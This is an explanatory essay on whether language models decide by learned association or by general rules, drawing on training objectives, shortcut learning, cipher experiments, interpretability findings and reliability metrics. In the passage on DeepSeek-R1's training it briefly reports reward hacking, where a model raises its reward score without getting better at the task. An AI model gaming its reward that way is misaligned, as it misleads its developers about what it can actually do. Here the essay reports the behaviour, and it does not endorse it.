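# Do Language Models Judge by Association? The Argument, the Evidence and the Consequences for High-Stakes Decisions

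## What association, reasoning and judgement mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, and in the process it also learns which words, facts and situations tend to go together. People now use these programs both to write and to decide whether an application meets a lender's rules, what a set of symptoms indicates, or which clause of a contract applies.

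Researchers disagree about how far to trust language models' answers. Some hold that the models judge by association, and so go wrong when the fact that should decide a case conflicts with the familiar pattern. Others hold that training also produces general procedures that work in unfamiliar cases. Still others consider the models' inner workings irrelevant and want only measurements of reliability. Much of the argument depends on what each stage of training rewards.

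### How training works

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a passage the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and training penalises it according to the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The penalty, summed over the passage, is the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and the bar means "given everything before it". Suppose the passage runs "where there's smoke there's" and the next token is "fire". A model that gave "fire" a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to its loss (with natural logarithms), while one that gave it 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) in the direction that lowers the total loss. Over trillions of tokens, "smoke" comes to raise the probability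 of "fire", and *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) attributes this to how often the two words occur together in the training text. But the formula doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities, so any method that lowers the loss will do.

This stage, pretraining, takes up most of the time needed to make a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it documents every step in making one openly published model family. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics and code, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days out of 56.

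After pretraining, a model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore train it next on example requests paired with good responses. The training objective hardly changes. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as learning to give a high probability to an expert's response, token by token. Developers then usually apply preference tuning. They supply pairs of responses, one better than the other, and shift the model towards the better one.

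Reasoning models need a further stage of training. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and by 2022 researchers had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a hard question improved the results. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought by default because their developers have trained them to, largely by reinforcement learning, which means learning from a score instead of from an example to copy. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic loop. The model writes several candidate solutions to a question, and a checking program gives each correct solution a 1 and any other a 0. The training process then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful solutions more likely and the failures less likely. A score that comes from an automatic test of the answer is called a checkable reward, and according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*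 (2026), training on such rewards is now the dominant way to make reasoning models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question its system generated 16 solutions and compared the reward r of each with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Leaving aside a separate reward for format, if 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so right solutions are reinforced more strongly when they are rarer. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, the Olmo developers removed questions that their model already answered too reliably, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports. DeepSeek put no constraint on the reasoning itself. Its experimental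 model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its chains of thought grew longer and came to include checks and fresh attempts.

All of this depends on a program that can check answers. *SARL* (2026) calls this dependence a bottleneck, because no program can return the 1 or the 0 when the right answer is ambiguous. For general requests, DeepSeek instead used a second network trained to predict preferences, in part from 66,000 pairs of responses. It used those preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because using them for longer led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. A disputed diagnosis or a question of legal fault is much more like these general requests than like a competition mathematics problem.

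### Association and principled reasoning

Association is a learned tendency for one word, fact or situation to call up another because the two have occurred together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* gives the example of salt and pepper, where the thought of one brings on the thought of the other with no rule or other thought in between. An association is not a claim, so someone who thinks of "toucan" on hearing "green" has not judged that any toucan is green.

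Inference, by contrast, does not depend on content. From "if it is an F, it is a G" and "it is an F", it follows that it is a G, and this holds for surgeons, toucans or invented words. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) treats this independence from content as the mark of a rule, and adds two points that popular accounts tend to miss. First, a rule can be a bad one, such as the formal but fallacious rule of concluding "it is an F" from "if F then G" and "it is a G". Second, a system can behave in line with a rule that is not built into it, so the behaviour does not prove that the system has the rule.

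"Reasoning" on its own is too loose a word for this dispute. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) collects definitions from the field and finds no settled meaning. One influential survey defines informal reasoning as a process that "relies on intuition, experience, and common sense". Much association would fit that definition, so the two sides could agree on every fact and still argue. Principled reasoning is narrower, and means reaching an answer by a rule or inference that holds regardless of the subject or how familiar the case is.

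A single system may both associate and reason. *The case for rules in reasoning* (Smith, Langston and Nisbett, 1992) proposed eight criteria for telling whether people use abstract rules and found substantial evidence that they do for several kinds of everyday problem. It also took seriously hybrid accounts that mix rules with remembered instances. Even a network of weighted connections, which resembles a set of associations, can implement a classical rule-following computer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Calling a model "only a statistical network" is therefore a weak argument that it doesn't reason. The steps a model writes out are also weak evidence that it does, because checkable rewards like DeepSeek's don't assess those steps.

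### A loan rule and a shortcut

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's monthly income is at least three times the monthly payment, and considers nothing else. Now suppose another system has learned from many past decisions and decides by job title alone.

| Applicant | Income | Payment | Income needed | Correct decision | Decision by job title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, full-time | 12,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | approve | approve |
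| Cleaner, part-time | 1,800 | 1,000 | 3,000 | refuse | refuse |
| Surgeon, one day a week | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | refuse | approve |
| Cleaner, full-time | 3,600 | 1,000 | 3,000 | approve | refuse |

If job title and the rule give the same answer for 970 of every 1,000 applicants, the system scores 97% and gets all of the other 30 wrong. Those 30 are atypical cases, in which the familiar pattern and the deciding fact point to different answers. The deciding fact, here the ratio of income to payment, determines the right answer even if everything else suggests another.

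Job title serves here as a shortcut, meaning a cue that usually predicts the right answer but does not make it right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularised the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to associate it with the local rate of pneumonia. The clearest example is their own toy experiment, in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons using pictures where stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes moved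 to other corners, it did no better than guessing.

Three different rules (shape, position and number of white pixels) fit the training pictures equally well, and a test set drawn from the same source cannot show which one the system has learned. This is a problem for anyone buying such a system, because the usual test of a program is to measure its accuracy on held-back data, and a shortcut passes that test by definition.

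Users can tell a language model the intended rule, which was impossible with the star-and-moon network. A bank, for example, can write "approve if income is at least three times the payment" at the top of every request. The important question is whether the model follows the written rule when the learned pattern favours a different decision.

Robust judgement means decisions that change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. If the part-time surgeon's payment falls from 2,000 to 1,300, the decision should change to approval, because 4,000 now exceeds 3,900. If only the word "surgeon" changes to "cleaner", the decision should stay the same. Both requirements are necessary; a program that refuses everybody, for example, meets the second but fails the first.

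Robust judgement is also distinct from principled reasoning. A program that required an income of twice the payment would apply the same rule to every profession, but it would wrongly approve the part-time surgeon. Conversely, a program that looked up the correct answer for every possible pair of figures in a stored table would always be right without performing any inference.

### When a decision is high-stakes

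Whether 30 errors in 1,000 are tolerable depends on what harm they cause and to whom. A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can cause serious harm that is hard to reverse and falls on people who did not choose the risk. Regulators use similar tests. *Article 7* of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before adding a use to the Act's register of "high-risk" systems. The criteria include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can reasonably opt out, whether a human can override the system, and how easily the outcome can be corrected. Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The high-risk rules for uses on that register apply from 2 December 2027. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sorts automated decisions into four levels, based partly on how long their effects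 last and whether they can be undone. Higher levels require stricter safeguards.

By these standards, wrongly refusing the cleaner is a moderately serious error, because an appeal could correct it. Giving a patient a drug they are allergic to is more serious, and the 97% is not very reassuring in that case.

### Mechanism, accuracy and atypical cases

Arguments about language models often confuse how a model reaches an answer, how often it is right, and whether it stays right in atypical cases. In the loan example, the job-title system is 97% accurate only while atypical applicants are scarce. In a town where a fifth of applicants were part-time surgeons and well-paid cleaners, its accuracy would drop to 80%, even though it worked in the same way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes a similar dependence in real evaluations, where rankings of AI agents and decisions to deploy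 them vary with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed alternative to a single accuracy figure. An agent here is a model that takes actions, such as editing a database, as well as writing answers. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, the paper measures consistency across repeated runs, robustness to disturbances, predictability of failure, and severity of harm. Across 15 models and two sets of tasks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The paper leaves harm out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise score well.

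Even so, the job-title system would do well on much of this scorecard. The scorecard's consistency measure averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The system always wrongly approves the part-time surgeon, so p is 0 for that applicant and 1 for the typical ones, and both give a perfect score of 1. Robustness to wording is accuracy after a paraphrase divided by accuracy before it. Paraphrasing an application leaves the job title in place, so this score is also 1. If the system attached 97% confidence to every decision, its calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, would be perfect too. The discrimination measure would reveal the problem, because it tests whether confidence is lower on failures than on successes. General reliability testing can therefore miss a shortcut almost entirely unless someone deliberately varies the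 deciding fact or the misleading cue.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) distinguish three kinds of failure in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. Fundamental failures stem from a model's architecture or training and appear across many kinds of task. Application-specific limitations are shortfalls in a particular domain, where a model does worse than people reasonably expect. Robustness failures occur when apparently adequate performance breaks down under minor variations. The survey examines behaviour and deliberately leaves open whether models reason as people do.

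These categories overlap, as the survey's own classifications show, because they sort failures by different criteria. "Fundamental" and "application-specific" describe a failure's source and reach, while "robustness" describes how it is revealed. If a model's loan decisions change with the job title, that establishes a robustness failure but not its source. The model might have seen too few good lending examples, which more data could fix, or next-token training might impair judgement in every field. The claim that language models judge by association concerns a fundamental failure, so errors in one domain cannot establish it alone.

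## The view that language models judge by association

People who hold that language models judge by association start from what all the models share, training on text, and argue from there to the errors they expect:

1. Training rewards whatever makes the next piece of text easier to predict.
2. In ordinary text, the answer that association suggests and the answer that reasoning would give are mostly the same.
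3. Training therefore seldom separates a model that associates from a model that reasons.
4. So a trained model's errors should gather where the two answers come apart.

The claim that training rewards prediction is true of pretraining by definition, since the pretraining loss measures prediction error, but it leaves out the rewards for checkable answers that are used to train reasoning models. The claim that association and reasoning mostly agree is an empirical one about text, and it probably holds better for some subjects than for others. The claim that errors cluster in atypical cases is a prediction that evidence could show to be false.

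The inference in the third line depends heavily on the word "seldom". Suppose the training text includes the bank's past decisions, the bank approved half of all applicants, and job title matches the decision 97% of the time. A model with no information about the outcome has an average loss of 0.69 per decision. A model that relies on job title, with 97% confidence, averages 0.13, and a model that applies the income rule has no loss. Using job title therefore achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement. Training still rewards learning the income rule, which adds the remaining fifth, mostly from the 30 applicants in every thousand whose job title doesn't match the decision. Whether the network learns the rule depends on how hard it is to learn and how many such decisions the text contains. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect shortcuts but doesn't guarantee them.

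### Text without the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), use a different argument to reach the stronger conclusion that a system trained only to predict strings cannot learn meaning. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent that a speaker uses it to convey. Meaning therefore consists of pairs (e, i), and understanding an expression e requires working out the intent i. Intents concern something outside language, as a request to open the window concerns an actual window. Bender and Koller argue that because the system's training data contain only form, it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions.

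They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it can send the praise that B used to send after similar-looking messages, and A reads meaning into the reply. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. To help her, the octopus would need to know what sticks and bears are, and the statistical patterns it has learned aren't enough.

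Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got a useless reply. Later models handle such requests far better, but that doesn't refute the argument, which applies only to systems trained solely on string prediction. Most current models are trained on more than that. In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a system trained on all the Java code on a large public website but never shown what any program does when it runs. A reasoning model that is rewarded when its code passes tests does get that information.

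A system can also fail to grasp meaning without making bad decisions. In the loan example, every fact that decides the case is on the page, and a system can work out that 4,000 is less than three times 2,000 without ever having handled money. The octopus argument is stronger when nobody has written down the deciding fact, as when a doctor notices that a patient looks much worse than the notes suggest.

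In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith draws a different distinction. He calls the calculating power of AI systems "reckoning" and reserves "judgement" for what his own university, the University of Toronto, summarises as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He wants people to hand over the reckoning tasks and strengthen their own commitment to judgement. In this sense, a program could presumably decide every loan application correctly without judging any of them, because it has no commitments and takes no responsibility. Smith's distinction matters for who should answer for a decision, but it doesn't predict error rates, so one could accept it and still doubt that models do worse in atypical cases.

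### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, turned the argument from training into an experiment. (Autoregression is the prediction of each word from the words before it.) They started from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input. The second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text, whatever the input. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Only one decoding fits, so the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, and how common the text is should make no difference. But a network that computes the fit only roughly will give wrong candidates some probability. If the right decoding fits nine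 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is fifty times as common, the wrong one comes out more than five times as probable.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to decode a shift-cipher message that read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". It succeeded with a shift of 13, which is popular online for hiding spoilers and over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. With a shift of 12, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence with little connection to the encoded letters. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, gives the overall accuracy on ciphers, which the table shows alongside results from other tasks.

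| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy when likely or common | Accuracy when unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probability of the correct output | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a sequence of words | Probability of the correct output | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Frequency of the version of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a shift cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

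These results are dated, since the GPT-4 version tested is from June 2023. McCoy and colleagues also claimed only that some cases are harder than others for a language model, not that any are impossible. For that purpose they used simple prompts, though they knew that a chain of thought would raise the scores.

The figures are also evidence against the view that the model only associates. GPT-4 correctly reversed 53% of the improbable word sequences, and it could not have drawn those answers from a stock of familiar phrases. A better explanation is that it carried out something like the reversal procedure, imperfectly, and filled the gaps with likely text. People do the same when they read a smudged letter. This usually helps, but it does harm when the unlikely reading is the correct one, for instance when a doctor prescribes an unusual dose on purpose.

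*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether training for reasoning removes the effect. It gave OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, a subset of the same tasks. The model's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely. Rare versions of a task lowered its accuracy much less than they had for earlier models. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. Differences between common and rare versions reappeared on harder problems, such as sorting lists in which every word began with "i".

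The model also wrote longer chains of thought when the correct answer was less likely, and far longer ones for the second-letter acronyms. McCoy and colleagues count this as further evidence of sensitivity to probability, but it is weak evidence for the associative view, because a model that works longer on an unfamiliar case and still gets it right is judging robustly. The cipher scores are stronger evidence, because the model was still less accurate when the correct answer was less likely, despite its longer chains of thought.

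The team offers two guesses about the cause. Writing a chain of thought is itself a form of text prediction, so the same bias could enter at every step, or the model may favour whichever chain leads to the more plausible answer. Outsiders couldn't check either idea because OpenAI hid the chains from users. The percentages come from a model more than two years old and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

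### Inside the arithmetic

Accuracy scores don't show what happens inside the network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of four freely available models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, as they completed short calculations such as "226 − 68 =". A network might have learned to subtract column by column, as a schoolchild would, or it might have memorised the answers.

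The team located the relevant parts by activation patching. They ran one calculation, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the internal values it produced. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" and swapped the recorded values into one component at a time. The components where a swap made 158 less likely and 38 more likely formed a circuit, the part of the network used for this task. When the team replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. They then repeated the swaps on single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the middle and late layers.

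Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One activates for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. Their effects add up to pick out the answer, which no single neuron does alone. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8. Then 158 is the only number that gets all three boosts. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their sorting procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable pattern.

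Nikankin and colleagues also showed that the model uses these heuristics to produce its answers. Disabling every neuron of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on calculations that fitted the type, and by less on others. Llama 3 had more relevant neurons, on average, for the calculations it got wrong than for those it got right, but their combined effect favored the right number too weakly. In Pythia, a model with public training snapshots, the heuristics were already the main mechanism in the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic, and the team found no sign of a competing method.

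This supports the argument from training quite well. Column subtraction would have lowered the loss on every such calculation, but training produced heuristics instead. However, these heuristics are very different from the association between "salt" and "pepper". Each is a condition on the numbers, and 3,200 neurons handle about half a million possible additions with results up to 1,000, which is much more compact than memorising them. The experiment also did not test whether the model gets unusual calculations wrong more often than usual ones.

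The finding also has limits. Llama 3 represents any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no separate digits to line up in columns. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that processes numbers digit by digit might work differently. Their models also had to give the answer immediately, whereas a reasoning model can write out the borrowing first.

### Six models rate the news

Most judgements, unlike arithmetic problems, have no undisputed answer. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tested how models judge the reliability of news outlets. They gave six models, including DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They then compared the models' answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose raters apply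 fixed criteria such as editorial standards and transparency.

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% of them, and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35%. Reliable outlets on the right fared worse than those in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so that a reliable conservative newspaper shares vocabulary with unreliable sites. If they are right, such a newspaper is in the same position as the well-paid cleaner in the loan example.

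The team then withheld the homepages and supplied only the web addresses. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini's score dropped from 0.86 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini's dropped only from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could therefore reach most of their verdicts without reading the outlets' content.

An experienced editor could also rate many of these outlets by name, and reputation is a sensible starting point. But it can mislead when an outlet changes hands and its standards collapse. One could test whether the models' ratings depend on the text or the name by putting one outlet's articles under another's address. Germani and Spitale (2025) ran an experiment closer to this in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*. Four models rated 4,800 statements while the researchers varied the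 named author, which was sometimes a person and sometimes another model. They report that changing the named source systematically biased the ratings.

Loru and colleagues also compared models with people. Fifty Italian-speaking volunteers with no training in fact-checking chose five of six criteria, ranked them, browsed an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and judged the outlet's reliability. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. On the 27 outlets that both groups assessed, the agents identified every unreliable one but were less accurate on the reliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also ranked transparency about ownership highly, though volunteers often put it last. The volunteers gave more weight than the agents to emotive language and professional writing.

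Such rankings do not show how the verdicts came about. Loru and colleagues suggest that putting accuracy first probably reflects comprehension and analysis in people, but learned associations in models. The ranking cannot support that contrast, because both groups put accuracy first, and the people who were supposedly analysing the content did about as well as chance. The agent also ranked its criteria before it had seen any of the outlet's pages, so its ranking was about news in general. The other agents scored the chosen criteria because the researchers told them to.

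A popular account in Scientific American relies more heavily on the text models generate when asked to state their criteria and justify their verdicts on headlines. It presents patterns in the justifications as a sign of what models do in place of human reasoning. But a justification is more generated text, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. A model asked how it reached 158 might well generate the textbook description of borrowing a ten from the next column, even though its neurons do no such borrowing. Stated criteria are therefore equally poor evidence of reasoning and of association. Withholding the homepages and patching the activations are better tests, because in both the researchers changed something and measured the effect on the answer.

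### Epistemia and the seven fault lines

Loru and colleagues use "epistemia" to mean the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) builds a general theory around this idea. It divides human judgement into seven stages, pairs each with a stage in a language model, and describes a "fault line" where the two diverge.

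| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | Pick out objects, people and intentions | Cut strings into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology | Draw on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
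| Causality | Use causal models and imagine alternatives | Use correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Express commitments and face consequences | Predict probable words |

The essay is a perspective piece that argues from other people's experiments and reports none of its own. Its seven claims need different kinds of support. The claim that a text model starts from tokens is plainly true. The claims about motivation and value resemble Smith's point about commitment, and a test of accuracy would do little to confirm or refute them. The claims about causality and metacognition are testable, and the essay states them more confidently than the evidence supports. A model must produce an output, but that output can be "I don't know", and researchers can measure whether the model gives that answer when it is likely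 to be wrong.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that epistemia persists even when the answers are accurate. They worry that readers get a finished answer without weighing the evidence themselves, and that fluent, confident prose makes this easy to overlook. This worry about readers is reasonable, but it is a different claim from the one based on how models are trained, because no number of correct answers in atypical cases could count against this worry.

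### From the training objective to the mechanism

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. The nodes are tokens, the edges carry learned probabilities, and an answer is a path through the graph. They infer that a model's conclusion is merely where the path ends, and that nothing inside the model distinguishes a true continuation from a false one.

The description is fair, but it doesn't follow that language models judge by association. A pocket calculator fits the same description, since after "226 − 68 =" it moves to "158" with probability 1. The graph shows how probable each next token is but not how the system computed that probability, and any rule or association would have to be in that computation.

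The argument from training has a similar gap, because the loss doesn't determine the method a network learns. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an online essay, grants that language models often learn shallow patterns, but cites small networks that learned fully general algorithms when trained on modular and binary addition. Nikankin and colleagues also cite such research, and say it is unclear whether the result extends to large general-purpose models. So training has produced an algorithm in some networks and a bag of heuristics in others, though both learned by predicting answers. Something besides the objective must explain the difference, perhaps the data, the size of the network or the way it reads numbers.

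McCoy and colleagues make a more limited claim, since they don't expect the training objective to explain everything about a model. They compare their method to explaining a body by the life it evolved for. Human back pain makes more sense once one knows that the mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs, though nobody could work out the spine's anatomy from that fact alone. They used the training objective to choose an experiment. Because a network trained on text should favour likely sentences, they kept the cipher the same and varied how likely the answer was.

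## The view that training also produces general procedures

The training loss does not determine which method a network learns, so a network could learn general rules as well as heuristics. People who think training produces both argue that predicting text already produces some general rules and that rewarding correct answers produces more. They also point to the AI proofs of 2026, which are hard to explain any other way. However, their best-understood example is a network far too small to write a sentence.

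### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Modular addition wraps round as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do modular addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 50 gives 37 because 150 − 113 = 37. The main network was a single-layer version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

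The network soon memorised the training pairs and got every one right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. A table of memorised answers could not have done this, because it would have no entries for the unseen pairs.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method. The network places each number a on a circle by computing

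cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), with w_k = 2πk/113

Here k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network relied on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Write α for the angle w_k a and β for the angle w_k b. The network combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

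This amounts to turning through one angle and then the other. Adding 113 to the sum adds only full turns, so the wrapping at 113 needs no separate step. For every candidate answer c, the network then computes cos(w_k(a + b − c)) and adds the results for the five values of k. A cosine is never more than 1, and all five equal 1 when c is the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest total.

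With a single value of k, some wrong answers would nearly tie with the right one. In the 100 + 50 example, k = 14 alone would give the wrong answer, 45, a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, 37. If all five cosines are used and count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4, because two of the other cosines are low for 45.

The team checked this account by removing parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything except those five cut its loss by 70%. When the team removed the signals that carry the five sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing.

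The network learned the rule partly because training included weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to stay small. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. The network developed this method between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed, and weight decay then removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never learned to perform well on unseen pairs.

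So a network trained only to predict answers can learn a rule because it is the most efficient way to predict them. It is much less certain that a language model will do the same. This network had one task and was trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, while arithmetic is a tiny part of what a language model must predict. The method also depends on the network's design. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions, can learn an algorithm that doesn't use the trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a different kind of network, an image generator that received the numbers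 as pictures.

### Circuits in a commercial model

Supporters cite Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) as evidence from a full language model. It traced computations inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers train a component that is easier to interpret to imitate parts of the network, then follow how its features (internal signals that tend to stand for one thing) affect one another on a given prompt. Because this component only approximates the network, they check their findings by changing the same signals in the original model.

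In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and, together with features for "capital", raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin", this change would not have affected its answer.

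The researchers also found such a direct link working alongside the two-step route, so a single answer can come partly from association and partly from inference. "Dallas, Texas" and "Texas, Austin" are both associations, as someone who favours the associative view could point out. But the model joined them in a way that still worked when the state in the middle changed, and this joining resembles a rule.

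The addition circuit is a more mixed case. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. This looks a lot like the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3. But the last-digit heuristic is fairly general, since the same features were also active in very different text, for instance when the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

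Other findings in the paper suggest that abstraction grows with capability. Claude 3.5 Haiku used some of the same circuits whatever the language of the prompt, and these shared circuits were more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. When writing verse, it also picked possible rhyming words before starting the line that would end with one of them. These are selected examples, however. The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the rest could involve much messier computations.

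### What checkable rewards reinforce

Pretraining and imitation reward text that resembles the training examples. A checkable reward depends on the final answer, so a chain of thought that sounds expert but ends in the wrong answer gets no reward. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) points out that this kind of reward leaves the model free to explore any steps that lead to correct answers.

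The loan example shows why this might favour the deciding fact. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each application, four using the income rule and twelve using job title. For the full-time surgeon, both methods give "approve", so all 16 attempts earn the same reward and, under DeepSeek's formula, the model learns nothing. For the surgeon who works one day a week, only the four attempts that used the income rule are right, so training reinforces those four and discourages the other twelve. At this stage, the model learns only from atypical cases, which all favour the income rule. In pretraining, by contrast, job title alone gave about four fifths of the possible improvement.

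This is a strong argument, but it depends on two conditions. First, the training set must contain atypical cases with correct answers. If the bank's past officers went by job title themselves, training on their decisions would reward the shortcut. Second, the model must sometimes use the income rule. If it goes by job title in all 16 attempts, they all fail and the model again learns nothing.

The second condition is behind a continuing dispute over whether checkable rewards create abilities or only bring out existing ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes both positions. One side argues that a model earns no reward for a solution it never produces, so this training can only amplify what the model could already do. The other side points to experiments on made-up tasks, in which training substantially raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If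 each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. This chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k. If training raises the success rate per attempt to 90%, pass@256 can hardly rise, and it seems natural to say that the model already had the ability before training. A large rise in pass@k is more like a new ability.

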